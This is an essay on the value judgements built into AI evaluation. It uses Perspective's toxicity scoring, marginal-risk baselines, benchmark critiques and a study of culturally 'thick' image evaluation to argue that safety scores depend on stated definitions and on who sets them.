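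Peters (2020), in *Values in science*, defends conditional claims of the form "if well-being is life satisfaction, then...". Scientists could use the definition most people accept, report how many people accept each definition, or choose one because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers who ignored what psychologists know about orphans when defining well-being would be doing their job badly. Peters also denies that mixed claims, whose definitions contain value judgements, are special. A scientist who defines well-being as life satisfaction has chosen to study life satisfaction and not happiness, which is an ordinary choice of subject. Stating the "if" guards against both overlooking the value judgement and telling people what well-being really is.

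Peters seems right about this as long as the "if" is stated. A researcher who reports a count of swear words has only picked a topic. But when the researcher calls that count "harm" without stating the "if", readers will assume that swearing is harmful and that whatever the researcher left out is not. Peters concedes that scientists and the people who report their work often leave out the "if".

### A safety score that has lost its condition

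Any score for safety involves a value judgement, because safety depends on what people want to protect. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a definition of risk as the uncertainty and severity of consequences for "something that humans value". Yet Hartmann and colleagues found research that used Perspective's toxicity score to draw conclusions about the safety of language models without explaining why toxicity should stand in for safety.

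Suppose a company announces that 98% of its model's replies were safe. If it used Perspective, the full claim might be that 98% of the replies to these prompts were safe, if a reply counts as safe when its first 501 characters score below 0.7 on the version running in March, regardless of who is talking to whom. Readers can tell from the full claim, but not from the announcement, that a politely worded reply with a fatal drug dose would count as safe.

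Routine details in the condition, such as the scorer's version, matter too. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on the toxicity test in HELM, a large collection of tests for language models. So "model A is less toxic than model B" could be true in one year and false in another, even though neither model had changed.

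An evaluator can state the wrong condition in good faith. Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason. A condition copied from the definition would therefore misdescribe the scores. This supports Alexandrova's point that value judgements recur throughout a study, down to the practical details, so one condition stated at the start won't capture them all.

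Risk assessments of the most capable models often omit another condition, the baseline. Developers commonly judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they use different baselines. Suppose that an amateur's chance of making a dangerous substance is 1% with a search engine, 4% with the models already on sale and 5% with a new one. The new model adds 4 percentage points compared with the search engine, but 1 compared with the existing models. If a developer called the added risk "small" without naming the baseline, readers couldn't tell which figure it meant.

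Even a complete conditional, such as "If safe means X, the model is safe", isn't enough for a school to decide whether to give the model to its pupils. The school must also decide whether to accept X as the definition of safe. Peters would presumably leave that decision to the school, which seems fair if the school knows it is making one. Some newer classifiers, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, make the decision visible by taking a written policy as part of their input. The user can then change the definition, though Hartmann and colleagues note that people track versions of these policies no better than they tracked versions of models.

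### Thick words and technical substitutes

The condition is easy to overlook partly because "toxic", like "harm", is a thick word, which judges as well as describes. "Good" and "right" are thin words, which evaluate without describing much. Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the judgement in a thick concept are separable. An evaluator can redefine "toxic" as "scores above 0.7", but most readers will still read it as a condemnation.

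Some intelligence researchers hope to avoid arguing about what intelligence is by studying g instead, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) reply in *Making Intelligence* that g covers only the most general level of ability, and that values still determine what the tests are for. Researchers defend the tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and careers, outcomes they chose because people care about them. The first test, from 1905, was meant to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and British schools later used such tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. If children in the less academic streams get fewer resources and do worse, the test will seem to have predicted their performance.

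They find the same kinds of choice in machine-learning benchmarks. SuperGLUE averages scores on eight language tasks to track progress towards "general-purpose" understanding, and none of the tasks is about toxicity. Somebody also has to decide which real-world outcomes a score should predict. Benchmarks can also entrench the methods that do well on them, because high scores attract researchers and funding. Nobody knows how well other kinds of model would perform with as much investment as neural networks have had.

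Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make a good case that values determine what a benchmark covers. But a model can still fail a test that the evaluator wanted it to pass, so the evaluator's wishes don't determine the results. Being open about values also doesn't guarantee sound measurement. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise HELM for presenting its choice of tasks as a value judgement and for including toxicity, but HELM measured toxicity with Perspective, and HELM's ranking changed when Jigsaw retrained that classifier.

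### Asking people about pictures of their own culture

If the definition is the problem, evaluators could ask the people concerned before writing one. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) did this for AI-generated images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. Their term "thick" comes from a different tradition, in which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished a thin description of a wink (an eye closes) from a thick one (somebody signals to a friend), an idea the anthropologist Clifford Geertz later took up. A thin evaluation might check that a building has the right number of towers, while a thick one asks what the picture conveys to people who live near the building.

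The study had 37 participants: 15 from India, 11 from Pakistan and 11 from Sri Lanka. Local partners recruited people with a variety of backgrounds. Each participant wrote prompts about their own culture, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented alone on the resulting images. They then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define "good" or "representation". They used the discussions to identify five qualities that participants cared about.

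| Quality | What participants noticed |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower properly |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan looked more Arab |
| Coherence | People were boating at a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

An outsider could easily look up the answer to only the first of these. The last can be a fault even if each picture is accurate, since many Pakistani men have beards.

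Participants also disagreed. One asked whether images of Pakistani cities should leave out the electricity poles, and another thought officials would want the most flattering pictures, whereas "we want to have stray cats". A Kashmiri woman said that adding women in hijabs, which might count as diversity elsewhere, showed only the majority where she lived. Some people knew an image was wrong but could explain why only by saying "there's a vibe".

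The study is good evidence that a single accuracy score would omit much of what its participants cared about. With only 37 people, chosen for variety, it can't establish how common their views are, and it produced no score for comparing two image models. An evaluator could write a rubric for the five qualities and ask local raters to apply it, though it would miss some of what the participants noticed but couldn't put into words. Qadri and colleagues want thick and thin evaluations to exist side by side.

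### The case against the number

Critics of quantification think that better definitions don't solve the main problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) objects to the power that benchmarks confer. A benchmark turns a limited result on a limited test into public evidence of "safety" or "reasoning". Buyers, journalists and regulators can't examine the choices behind the number, so they have to defer to it. Whoever defines a popular benchmark influences what thousands of other people work on, and well-funded companies are best placed to turn a high score into customers and prestige. Companies sometimes also fund the tests used to score their models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by Epoch AI, and neither organization disclosed the partnership until OpenAI released a model that did well on it.

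Branford and Kraft describe the harms using four of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's "faces of oppression". Researchers put their effort into scores that mainly benefit others (exploitation). Those who lack computing power or work on less widely spoken languages get little recognition (marginalisation). Many people take part with no say over the rules (powerlessness), and one group's standard is treated as neutral (cultural imperialism). Branford and Kraft don't blame most researchers individually, but they call the injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system and don't.

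Perspective, for example, tends to rate African American English as more toxic than it is, and developers have used it to remove "toxic" text from training data. Models trained on the remaining text see less of the dialect and may handle it worse. Developers then use Perspective to test those models, and a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score. The test contains the same error as the filter, so the harm to Black users never appears in the results, and all of this can happen without anyone intending it.

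The argument about small laboratories is less convincing. Branford and Kraft don't separate the effect of benchmarks from the cost of computing, which would favour rich companies under almost any method of evaluation. They also accept that science needs some shared standards and that no better alternative to benchmarks has emerged.

### Judgements that nobody wrote down

Suppose the company in the earlier example replaced its safety score by asking three senior employees to read some replies and decide whether the model was safe. They would still have to choose which replies to read, which harms to worry about and how much risk to accept. But outsiders would have no definition to criticise and no result to reproduce. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that evaluation is never value-neutral, and concludes that evaluators should identify and document their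 value judgements so that others can hold them accountable.

Much of the evidence against Perspective exists because it produced numerical scores. Researchers could show that it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw's own tests found that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The same biases in a human moderator might have gone unnoticed for years. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

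Still, researchers who found that Perspective was unfair to a dialect couldn't correct the unfairness. They couldn't explain it either, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who its annotators were or exactly what it had told them. The reply is therefore a much better answer to the objection that numbers hide choices than to the objection that they shift power. To address the shift in power, Hartmann and colleagues want affected communities to help define toxicity, with their disagreements recorded, and want the instrument to be independent of the companies whose models it tests.

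That is close to Alexandrova's third rule and has the same difficulties. A panel that represents the whole population could vote to treat a minority's dialect as rude. Alexandrova says the outcome deserves trust at least from people who have been heard and whose views are "admissible in a democracy", but somebody has to decide which views those are. The British statisticians settled many disputes by including as many indicators as they could. A comment filter can't do that, because it has to either keep or remove each comment. Alexandrova admits that such consultations are expensive and may not work.

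Peters would add that a lack of consultation may be unfair without making a result any less objective. A small elite could produce objective knowledge about well-being under an obscure definition. He and Alexandrova partly mean different things by "objective". For Peters, a toxicity score is objective if the evidence supports it under a stated definition, whether or not people like that definition. Alexandrova also requires that the people affected have reasons to trust the definition. Perspective did badly by both standards, because its scores could change without notice and outsiders couldn't find out whose idea of rudeness it had learned.
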